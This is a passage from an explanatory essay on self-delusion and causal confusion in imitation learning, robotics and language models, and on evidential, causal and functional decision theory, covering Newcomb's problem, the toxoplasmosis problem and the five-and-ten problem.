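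To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of agents learning simple control tasks and video games. Agents with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as agents without it, or never did. In Pong, the agent with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better but scored worse. The researchers found the same pattern in an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues. A system given its own recent path predicted human driving better than one without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions.

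The proposed remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find the best subset by trying different ones in the environment or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. This usually solved the problem with far fewer questions to the expert than the standard method, in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that the failure in de Haan and colleagues' experiments is a severe case of ordinary error accumulation, not a problem of causality, which would also rule out self-delusion. The learner in those experiments observes everything that matters, so there is no hidden common cause. With enough data covering every situation, and a sufficiently flexible model, plain imitation would recover the expert's policy. Without them, a small mistake takes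 the learner into situations that the expert rarely visited, where it makes more mistakes, and relying on its own previous action speeds this up.

If a learner has an error rate of ε on the expert's recordings and the task lasts T steps, the expected number of errors can grow as fast as T²ε, compared with about Tε if an expert corrects the learner in the situations it reaches. At one error in 10,000 decisions over 1,000 steps, that is up to 100 errors instead of about 0.1.

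An example from Vuorio and colleagues does involve a hidden cause. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice they can't see. A car trained on recordings of their driving, but not given the forecast, may infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. More recordings would only give it a more precise estimate of how speed relates to ice among drivers who know the forecast.

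| Failure | Source | Would unlimited recordings that cover every situation cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error accumulation | Small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations | Yes |
| Causal confusion | The learner relies on a cue that its own actions produce | Yes, according to Spencer and colleagues |
| Self-delusion | The expert's actions depended on something the learner can't observe | No |

In practice the boundary is less clear, because engineers seldom know everything the demonstrator saw. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake-light example as a case of hidden causes, since a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. If the cameras show the hazard clearly, Spencer and colleagues' account applies, but if they miss it, the car may be deluded as well as confused. The remedies also overlap, since having an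 expert correct the learner in the situations it reaches helps with all three failures.

### Driving and robotics today

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge in autonomous driving and lists remedies such as randomly hiding the car's past motion during training. Some newer systems add a language model that can describe the scene and explain the car's decisions. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called CausalDriveBench, these systems' accuracy at answering causal questions is unrelated to their accuracy at predicting the car's path. A system that can identify a pedestrian as the reason to brake may therefore be braking because of something else.

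Many of the best robot policies avoid the problem by ignoring the past. This rules out tasks such as adding two spoonfuls of sugar to a coffee, where the robot has to remember what it has done. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that do use their history. In one simulated task, a robot enters a fixed seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change each time, so it must track how many it has pressed. The team trained its network to report this number as well as choose actions. The reports became more accurate on new recordings of the expert. But when the robot acted for itself, the accuracy of the reports fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate dropped from 55.5% to 19%.

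All the information the robot needs is in its history, so this is not self-delusion. Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert demonstrations contain few mistakes or recoveries. Training the network to predict 50 actions at a time instead of 10 helped considerably. Their method keeps only a few important moments, such as each press of a button, so that histories with different irrelevant details look alike. On real robots, its success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative.

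Better data may be another solution. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave a large robot model a memory of up to 15 minutes and found that it performed well without special measures against causal confusion. They suggest that the size and variety of the training data may explain this. The data also included the robot's own attempts and human corrections, which should help according to both Spencer's and Ortega's accounts, but the study doesn't show how much these contributed.

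A high success rate doesn't show that a robot is using its memory properly, because the robot can recover later from a wrong decision. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested this with a robot model that had to return a block to the tray it came from. The model had succeeded in all 20 ordinary simulated trials. They then created 64 pairs of histories that ended in identical scenes but in which the block had come from different trays. Changing the memory changed the robot's movements in every pair, but the robot reliably headed for the correct tray under both memories in only 20 pairs. In another task, the movements again changed every time, but the robot chose the same tray whichever memory it had.

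### Language models

Text seems likely to cause self-delusion, because people write about things they know and their readers don't. A model that learns to predict what people write also learns to treat their statements as evidence. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts what comes next from text that includes its guess. Suppose that people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time, and that this guess had a 10% chance of being right. A model that conditions on its guess will continue as if it were 95% sure that Maxwell wrote the paper, and may describe Maxwell's other work.

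Ortega and colleagues suggest that a model should treat the words it generates as interventions and the user's words as observations. This is difficult to learn because the same word can come from either. Three binary symbols have 8 possible histories, but 64 if the model must also distinguish symbols it observed from symbols it produced. Chat models receive markers that show who wrote each message, which could serve the same purpose as an efference copy. Whether a model uses them this way depends on its training. Douglas and colleagues expect the problem to shrink when models are trained on their own answers with human feedback, as is usual, but their experiments used only small models and simple games.

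A direct test could give a model the same uncertain statement once as its own guess and once as a report from somebody who knew the answer. A model that treats its own words as interventions should rely on the report but not on the guess. Two recent experiments address related questions about how language models use their own actions and writing.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to work out the hidden rule in a "black box", which was a short program, a set of rules for forming strings of symbols, or an equation for a consumer's preferences. When the model received only random examples, it stopped improving after about ten. It did better when it could also choose its own queries, and it kept improving with more queries.

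Geng and colleagues then gave the queries and results from these sessions to GPT-4o as ready-made examples. The model did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. However, the examples left out the analysis it had written while choosing them, which could account for the difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model learns more from data when it knows that its own actions produced them. Self-delusion could not arise here, because nobody who knew the hidden rule had chosen the queries, so a query by itself was not evidence about the rule.

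In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's position and other facts from its internal activity, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The "belief–action gap" is the value the model loses by not taking the best action according to these estimates. Reasoning before acting reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27.

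Reasoning did not make the model's estimated beliefs more precise. The classifiers used to estimate them identified the model's exact position in 35% of new cases before reasoning and only 13% afterwards. In three cases described in the paper, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. These results depend on the classifiers, which can detect information in the network but not whether the network uses it. Still, they suggest that a model can have the information it needs and fail because of how it turns that information into action.

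In the part of the study most relevant to self-delusion, the team took the beginning of the model's written reasoning from one decision and inserted it into another, where the model had chosen a different move. The model still had the full grid, but it gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that fitted the inserted reasoning and only 13–17% to the one it had originally chosen.

A single sentence could have a similar effect. When the team added a statement that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if its original choice had a probability below 70%, and still switched in 62.5% of cases if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move less than 10% of the time. A wrong statement in the model's reasoning can therefore override what it observes. This is closer to error accumulation than to self-delusion, because the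 model could see the whole grid and the statement could not be evidence of anything hidden.

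## Should an agent count its own choice as evidence about the world?

Self-delusion is an error because the hidden state did not influence the agent's choice. If the hidden state did influence the choice, or if somebody has already predicted the choice, then the choice is evidence about the state or the prediction. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should use this evidence while it is still choosing.

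The usual starting point is the theory Leonard Savage published in 1954. An agent should take the action a with the highest expected utility,

Σₑ Pₐ(e) u(e),

where u(e) measures how much the agent wants outcome e, and Pₐ(e) is the probability of e if the agent takes a. A dualistic model supplies Pₐ directly. When a hidden state may influence both the action and the outcome, evidential decision theory fills it in with P(e | a) and causal decision theory with P(e | do(a)), as Everitt and colleagues set out.

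Philosophers developed causal decision theory before Pearl's notation existed, and they write the second probability in several ways. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from statements of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen". All these versions recommend the same acts in each case below.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

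| Payoff | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to the opaque box being full if it takes only that box, and 0.01 if it takes both. Taking only the opaque box therefore has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

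A causal agent uses the same probability p that the million is in the box whether it takes one box or both, because its choice can't alter what is already there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent takes both whatever p is, and the predictor's accuracy makes no difference.

With these prizes, taking one box has the higher evidential value even if the predictor is much weaker, as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that such weak predictors are common. Employers, for example, guess whether a worker will be honest. A predictor that could read an AI system's source code might do much better.

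Philosophers have not settled the question. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

### The toxoplasmosis problem

Evidential reasoning looks much less attractive in another example. Half of all agents carry a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. An agent that doesn't know whether it is infected is handed a kitten. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time, and healthy ones 20% of the time. Petting adds 1 point to the agent's score, and the illness subtracts 10.

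If the agent pets the kitten, the chance that it is infected is 0.8. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.2. The evidential values are

- Pet: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Don't pet: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

so an evidential agent hands the kitten back. A causal agent keeps the chance of infection at 0.5 throughout, which makes petting worth −4 and not petting worth −5. Refusing to pet the kitten seems pointless to many people, including some who would take one box from Newcomb's predictor, since the agent gives up a small pleasure and is no less likely to have the parasite.

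Philosophers more often tell this story about a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Robert Stalnaker gave an early version in a 1972 letter, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980). His smoker thinks it equally likely that a gene explains the link between smoking and cancer and that smoking causes cancer. The smoker should worry about smoking only to the extent that it might be the cause. P(cancer | smoke) combines the two possibilities, while P(cancer | do(smoke)) includes only the causal one.

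### Dominance and the fixed past

The basic argument for taking both boxes is that this pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whether the opaque box is full or empty. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Dominance arguments can go wrong, however. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying affects whether he passes. Causal theorists hold that the argument is sound in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has already set the boxes' contents when the agent chooses.

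Causal decision theorists don't deny that the choice is evidence. Stalnaker held that in Newcomb's problem, someone who has taken both boxes should bet that the opaque one is empty, and someone who has taken only that one should bet that it is full. The choice could have changed the fair odds for these bets, but not the contents of the box. In Stalnaker's words, "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act. David Lewis, another founder of causal decision theory, called the evidential approach "an irrational policy of managing the news".

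If the predictor is perfect, the agent is certain to leave with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Causal theorists still favor taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that an agent who takes one box and finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. This is true, but it is an odd reason to rely on when the agent is certain that nobody ever leaves with $1,001,000.

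### Average results

One-boxers reply that agents who take one box end up richer. With the 99% accurate predictor, a thousand agents who take one box can expect about $990 million in total, while a thousand who take both can expect about $11 million. Everyone knows this in advance, so a theory that recommends taking both boxes seems to recommend the choice that leaves agents with less money.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice between a million and a thousand. The predictor had left most of them an empty box, and they took all the money there was. On this view the predictor rewards irrational people, so one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

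Lewis then argued that one-boxers don't have to accept this reply. Suppose the predictor instead promises the million to anyone predicted to make the choice that is irrational under evidential theory. If the agent believes the promise, making that choice becomes strong evidence that the agent will get the million, so the choice is now rational under evidential theory and the promise contradicts itself. Evidential theorists can therefore never expect to face a predictor who makes them poor for choosing rationally by their own standard, and they can keep treating poor results as a sign of bad choices. Lewis called this a standoff. The later paper *Richness and rationality* also holds that the argument from riches doesn't settle the matter.

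*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) proposes that causal theorists should count the wealth that agents create instead of the wealth they end up with. By that measure, a two-boxer adds $1,000 to what it would otherwise have had, and a one-boxer forgoes $1,000. One-boxers are unlikely to accept this measure, because it already assumes that the million doesn't depend on the choice.

The toxoplasmosis problem is a stronger objection to the argument from average results. Agents that leave the kitten alone average −2 points and those that pet it average −7, so the same comparison would favour leaving it alone. Yet hardly anyone thinks the petters made a mistake, because the two groups differ mainly in how many of them were infected beforehand. A two-boxer can likewise argue that one-boxers and two-boxers differ mainly in how many of them had the million waiting before they chose. Everitt and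 colleagues count both one-boxing and petting as the winning moves, and conclude that neither theory is satisfactory. Average results alone don't support both verdicts, which also require a reason for treating the prediction differently from the parasite.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists have tried to show that their theory leads to the same choices as causal theory. Suppose the parasite affects behaviour only by producing a noticeable urge to pet cats, which 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones feel. An agent that notices the urge already knows that its chance of infection is 0.8. Petting the kitten provides no further evidence about infection, so petting is worth −7 and not petting is worth −8. For an agent without the urge, the values are −1 and −2. In both cases, even an evidential agent should pet the kitten. Noticing the urge has the same effect as seeing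 the forecast in the umbrella example, where conditioning and intervention agreed once "rainy" was in the robot's history.

The description of Newcomb's problem includes no such urge, but in the early 1980s Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent can find one by examining itself. Whatever allows the predictor to foresee a rational agent's choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent knows these, its choice gives it no further information about the prediction, and the evidential calculation also favours taking both boxes. Richard Jeffrey, who had developed evidential decision theory, made a similar argument.

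Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains a problem that Brian Skyrms found in this argument. Consider an agent that begins undecided, leans towards whichever act currently looks better, and learns less from its choice as it becomes surer of what it will do. At first taking one box looks better, so the agent leans that way, and the difference between P(full | one box) and P(full | both) shrinks. When the difference reaches 0.001, it is worth $1,000, the same as the money in the transparent box. The two acts then look equally good, and deliberation stops with the agent almost sure that it will take one box.

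Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop there, because its choice would still be some evidence about the box, so it has more to learn about its own inclinations. In Huttegger's model, the agent keeps learning, the difference falls below 0.001, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

This defence works only for an agent with enough access to its own reasons. Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who can't tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other causes. Huttegger thinks the best version of a theory should be judged by how it guides a capable agent, but agrees that the defence can fail if the agent believes the predictor knows more than the agent does about how it decides. An AI system could easily be in this position if the predictor had its source code and could run it in advance. Slezak reports in *Newcomb's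 Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that by 2004 Jeffrey no longer regarded Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. Part of the difficulty is whether an agent may assign probabilities to its own acts while it deliberates.

### Evaluating the procedure instead of the act

Functional decision theory offers a reason to treat the prediction and the parasite differently. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should regard its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes how to calculate this. The modeller adds the function to the causal graph as the only cause of the action and connects it to anything else that depends on the same function, such as a prediction or a copy of the agent. The agent then considers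 each possible output. A different output would have changed Newcomb's prediction, because the predictor was in effect working out the same function, but it would not have changed who caught the parasite. The table assumes even odds, for the causal agent, that the opaque box is full.

| Value of each act | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 | $990,000 |
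| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 | −4 |
| Don't pet the kitten | −2 | −5 | −5 |

Updateless decision theory applies the same idea to whole policies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box after seeing the money. Evidential and causal agents take both boxes after seeing the million. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it saw the boxes, so it takes the million and leaves the $1,000 in the other box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, that policy is worth about $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for always taking both boxes.

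Causal theorists object that this confuses a good disposition with a good act. They can agree that an agent should make itself into a one-boxer before the predictor examines it. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a causal agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. It signs if it can do so before the prediction, because signing is worth $700,000 and refusing is worth $501,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the resulting position, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it. Both sides then agree about which kind of agent will do well, but they still disagree about whether an agent that could take $1,001,000 has any reason to leave $1,000 of it behind.

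### Sequences of decisions

In a longer task, an agent's past choices are part of its history and its future choices are part of its plan, and either might be evidence. Everitt and colleagues extended the two older theories to this setting. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the percept that follows it and π the agent's policy. The value of taking a and then following π has three possible definitions:

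- Action-evidential: V(ha) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) [u(e) + V(hae)]
- Policy-evidential: V(ha) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, π) [u(e) + V(hae)]
- Causal: V(ha) = Σₑ P(e | h, do(a)) [u(e) + V(hae)]

V(hae) is the value of continuing with π from the new history, and V is zero after a fixed final step. Conditioning on π means conditioning on the agent taking the actions π prescribes at every remaining step. Under the action-evidential rule, the agent treats its next action as evidence about the world, whereas under the policy-evidential rule the evidence is that it is the kind of agent that follows π. In all three cases, the agent must choose a policy that it will still prefer to follow at every later step.

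Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent gets the same probabilities from intervening on its whole future policy as from the causal rule above, so this does not give a fourth rule. Later actions do not affect the calculation because setting them from outside gives no information about earlier percepts.

A causal agent does still learn from its past actions. Its prediction expands to

P(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ P(s | h) P(e | s, h, a),

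and h includes what it has already done. If it has petted every kitten so far, it should suspect that it has the parasite. This would be self-delusion if the hidden state had no influence on those choices, but the model assumes that it may have.

Everitt and colleagues' *Newcomb with Looking* shows how the rules differ. Before choosing, the agent may look inside the opaque box. The box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whether or not the agent looks. There are six policies:

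| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

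The two evidential rules disagree about looking and then taking one box. Looking is not itself evidence about the box, so an action-evidential agent expects to find the million half the time, and values the policy at $500,000. A policy-evidential agent also counts the fact that it is going to take one box. The chance that the box is full is then

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99,

which makes the policy worth $990,000.

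But a policy-evidential agent wouldn't carry out this plan. After it has seen the million, its choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, and taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it has seen an empty box, taking both is worth $1,000 instead of nothing. Any agent that looks will therefore take both boxes, whichever of the three rules it follows. Both evidential agents foresee this, so they prefer not to look, and take one box. By the figures in the table, an action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and a policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. A causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it expects $501,000 either way.

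In the umbrella example a free percept was worth 7 points, and the robot could always have ignored it. An evidential agent can't ignore what it sees in the box, so it may pay money to avoid looking. Causal theorists regard this as a serious fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Evidential theorists can reply that agents that look go on to take both boxes, and 99% of agents that take both find the opaque box empty, so those who look earn only about $11,000 on average. The action-evidential estimate of $501,000 for looking is too high because it leaves out what the agent could predict about its own next step.

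The two evidential rules can also lead to different actions. In a longer version of the toxoplasmosis problem, the agent can give up 4 points to see a doctor who removes the parasite, or skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten later. An action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. A policy-evidential agent also treats the fact that it would refuse to pet a kitten as a sign that it is healthy. It values skipping the doctor at about −3.5, so it skips the visit.

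But this difference depends on an arbitrary detail of the model. Some infected agents fall ill without meeting a kitten, and the model still gives them a second action, with two equally likely options and no effect. Conditioning on the policy fixes this action too, which halves the weight of the histories in which the agent falls ill this way. Without the meaningless action, the policy-evidential value of skipping the doctor would be about −5.1, and both agents would see the doctor. The two rules do differ in general, but the example also shows that a policy-evidential agent can draw conclusions about its health from a meaningless choice.

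The causal agent's decision depends on a different modelling choice. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can rewrite any of these problems with a single hidden state by treating all the hidden uncertainty as randomness in the percepts. Every history keeps the same probability, and both evidential agents choose as they did before. The causal agent no longer has an uncertain hidden state to hold fixed, so it makes the same choice as the action-evidential agent and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. As in the prize-or-frog game, a modeller can't tell from records of choices and outcomes which model is correct. Everitt and colleagues describe the general question of what to put in the hidden state as open.

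## Can an agent predict an action it is still choosing?

Huttegger's agent tracks how likely it is to take each of Newcomb's boxes until it becomes certain that it will take both. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent should have no such probabilities, or, in Levi's slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction. The thesis covers only the options an agent is choosing between now, so the agent can still estimate what others will do, or what it will do itself tomorrow.

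*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) defends a weak and a strong version of the claim in its title. In the weak version, a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility. In the strong version, the agent should not assign probabilities to its options at all, although it may be certain that it will take one of them.

### Betting on one's own action

Decision theorists often measure an agent's probabilities by its betting rates. Suppose an agent would pay at most 45 points for a bet that returns 100 points if it rains, and would sell the same bet for no less than 45. Its probability of rain is then 0.45.

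Bets on the agent's own choice work differently. After the forecast "rainy", the umbrella robot expects 56 points if it takes the umbrella and 28 if it leaves it. Suppose someone offers it a bet on leaving the umbrella, with a stake of 60 points and a return of 90. The gain of 30 exceeds the 28 points the robot would lose by leaving the umbrella, so it should accept the bet and leave the umbrella. A bet with a stake of 20 and a return of 30 has the same ratio of stake to return, but it gains only 10, so the robot should refuse. Since its willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the ratio, it has no betting rate for leaving the umbrella. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's 1977 argument in this way.

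Levi's own argument concerns bets on the better option. Suppose a bet returns 10 points if the robot takes the umbrella. The robot can choose the bet and the umbrella together, so it loses nothing by staking up to 10 points. Its betting rate is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, it is certain that it will take the umbrella. The weak thesis then implies that leaving the umbrella is not an option. The same reasoning applies whenever one option is better than the rest, so principles of rational choice would never rule out anything the agent could choose. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has probabilities for its options. He accepts that it could assign them without contradicting itself, but thinks they would be useless for making the decision.

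Rabinowicz finds a gap in both arguments. Spohn's argument assumes that once the robot has bought the bet, it is certain that it will leave the umbrella. The robot would then have to be certain that it will act rationally, which conflicts with the weak thesis. Levi's argument assumes that an agent willing to do two things together is willing to do either one by itself. But a motorist behind a slow vehicle, for example, may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Levi replies that the robot controls both the bet and the umbrella, so it has no reason for doubt. He adds that if the robot doesn't control whether it takes the umbrella, it isn't deliberating about that.

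The betting arguments also require every probability an agent holds to show up in its bets. Rabinowicz rejects this, and James Joyce argues in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002) that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Offering a bet can change an agent's belief even though the agent already had one, just as a warm thermometer changes the temperature of a small cup of water.

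The dispute matters for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor is 99% accurate in both directions, so that each choice makes the matching prediction 99% likely and each prediction makes the matching choice 99% likely. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box and q the probability that the predictor expects it to. Then

p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p),

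and the only solution is p = q = 0.5. The agent's beliefs about the predictor have committed it to a probability for its own choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Rabinowicz, who gives the general form of these equations, answers that evidential decision theory needs only the probability of each prediction given each choice. Those figures alone leave p open.

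### Making a prediction false

Another argument is that an agent who is free to choose can apparently make any prediction about its choice false. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers an agent who does the opposite of any prediction he sees, including his own. Even if no randomness were involved, someone with complete information about him could not show him a correct prediction. But they could still predict his choice correctly if they hid the prediction from him. The example therefore limits what this agent can know about his choice, without making the choice unpredictable. It also applies only to agents who defy predictions. The umbrella robot could read a prediction that it would take the umbrella and still take it.

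*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains how Joyce uses the agent's freedom to argue for the opposite conclusion. An agent's belief about what it will decide can make itself true, so the belief is evidence for itself. In Joyce's model, the agent becomes more confident that it will choose an act as the act comes to look better, and it normally stops deliberating when it is certain. While deliberating, it can ignore its past record. Joyce adds that an act's probability must never count for or against choosing it, because "I will probably do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

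Alan Hájek also rejects the thesis, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes one of his examples. A man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. Yet other people, who know less about him, may estimate both. His probabilities would also vanish when he began deliberating and return when he stopped, which is not how Bayesian beliefs are supposed to change.

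Liu and Price answer that gaps like these are ordinary. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning. Similarly, if a detective is 75% sure at lunch that the butler did it and then spends the afternoon thinking over new evidence, she has no settled estimate until she finishes. Liu and Price treat deliberation as the same kind of update, applied to what one will do.

A deeper reason comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. A hotel guest who is deciding whether to have toast answers "Will I have toast today?" by considering whether to have it, not by looking at a record of past breakfasts, even though the record is a good way to predict tomorrow's breakfast. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain that controls the volunteer's behaviour, and announce that it will make the volunteer take a walk at lunchtime.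 The volunteer can predict the walk from this evidence without having decided to take it.

Liu and Price think much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Joyce classifies an intention that is still forming as a kind of belief, while Frank Ramsey, who pioneered measuring belief by bets, did not. If an "agent" may include a phone that predicts its owner's choices, some agents plainly assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

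For artificial agents, this last point shows that such predictions are possible, since an engineer can add a module that makes them. Joyce's requirement, which Levi would also accept, is harder to meet: the prediction must not affect how good the options look. An agent can easily violate it by calculating the value of its options from a model that includes itself.

### Actions with probability zero

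Conditioning on an action a involves dividing by P(a). If the agent is certain that it won't do a, the result is 0/0, and the agent has no estimate of what a would bring about. An agent that knew its own program well enough could be in this position for every action except the one it will take. Intervention doesn't require dividing by P(a), so it avoids the problem as long as the model specifies what each action would do in each hidden state. Ramsey treated conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, which also avoids it. Both approaches need another source for the values that the ratio can't supply.

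This is why Everitt and colleagues require every action to have a positive probability, a condition called action-positivity. For every hidden state s, and every history h that is possible in that state, the agent's model μ must satisfy

μ(a | s, h) > 0 for every action a.

This conflicts with their assumption that the agent's policy is deterministic, meaning that the agent plans exactly one action in each situation. They accept the conflict and point out that an embedded agent's surroundings might alter its program and make it do something it hadn't planned.

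Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use a similar condition for an agent whose model is a weighted average of many hypotheses about itself and its world. The average must contain a "grain of uncertainty", meaning it gives every possible history a positive probability. It meets this condition if it includes one hypothesis in which all actions and percepts are uniformly random.

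These conditions ensure that an estimate exists, but not that it is sensible. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and only the random hypothesis allows it to take the ten. When the agent conditions on taking the ten, Bayes' rule shifts all the weight to that hypothesis, however little it had before. If the hypothesis makes payouts of $0, $5 and $10 equally likely, the agent values the ten-dollar note at $5, the average of the three.

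An action-positive model can do worse. Suppose that, in the model, one agent in 1,000 has a fault that makes it pick a note at random and then lose it, while a sound agent takes the ten only once in a million choices. An agent that takes the ten is then 99.8% likely to be faulty. If agents condition on their action, they value the ten at about 2 cents and the five at about $5, so sound agents take the five, as the model predicted. If they instead treat the action as an intervention, the chance of a fault stays at 0.1%, and the ten is worth $9.99.

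This has the same structure as the toxoplasmosis problem, with the fault in place of the parasite. The parasite produced the correlation in that problem, but here the agents' own reasoning sustains it. Sound agents avoid the ten only because taking it would be a sign of a fault, and taking it is a sign of a fault only because sound agents avoid it.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can make a similar mistake without any fault. It again chooses between $5 and $10 and cares only about money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The world's program simply sets U equal to A. The agent has this program and its own source code, and searches for proofs of statements of the form

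"If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y."

If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, because the $10 is better.

The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P. This is surprising because the quoted statement doesn't assume that P is provable. Now let P be the statement "If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0."

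1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of this kind. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The world's program then gives U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent has not taken the $10. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is also true.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this, because it has both programs.
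6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The statement the agent proved is true. The agent could also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" directly from the world's program, and both statements can be true because A is not 10. The agent's mistake is to use the "if" of logic to answer a question about what would happen if A were 10. Researchers call the result a spurious counterfactual.

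Limiting the length of the search may not help, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources. The designer could instead have the agent look for the shortest proofs first and act on the first comparison it finds. The agent would then take the $10, since the proof that each note is worth its face value is very short. But if the world's program is harder to analyse, the sensible proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent could find the spurious one first.

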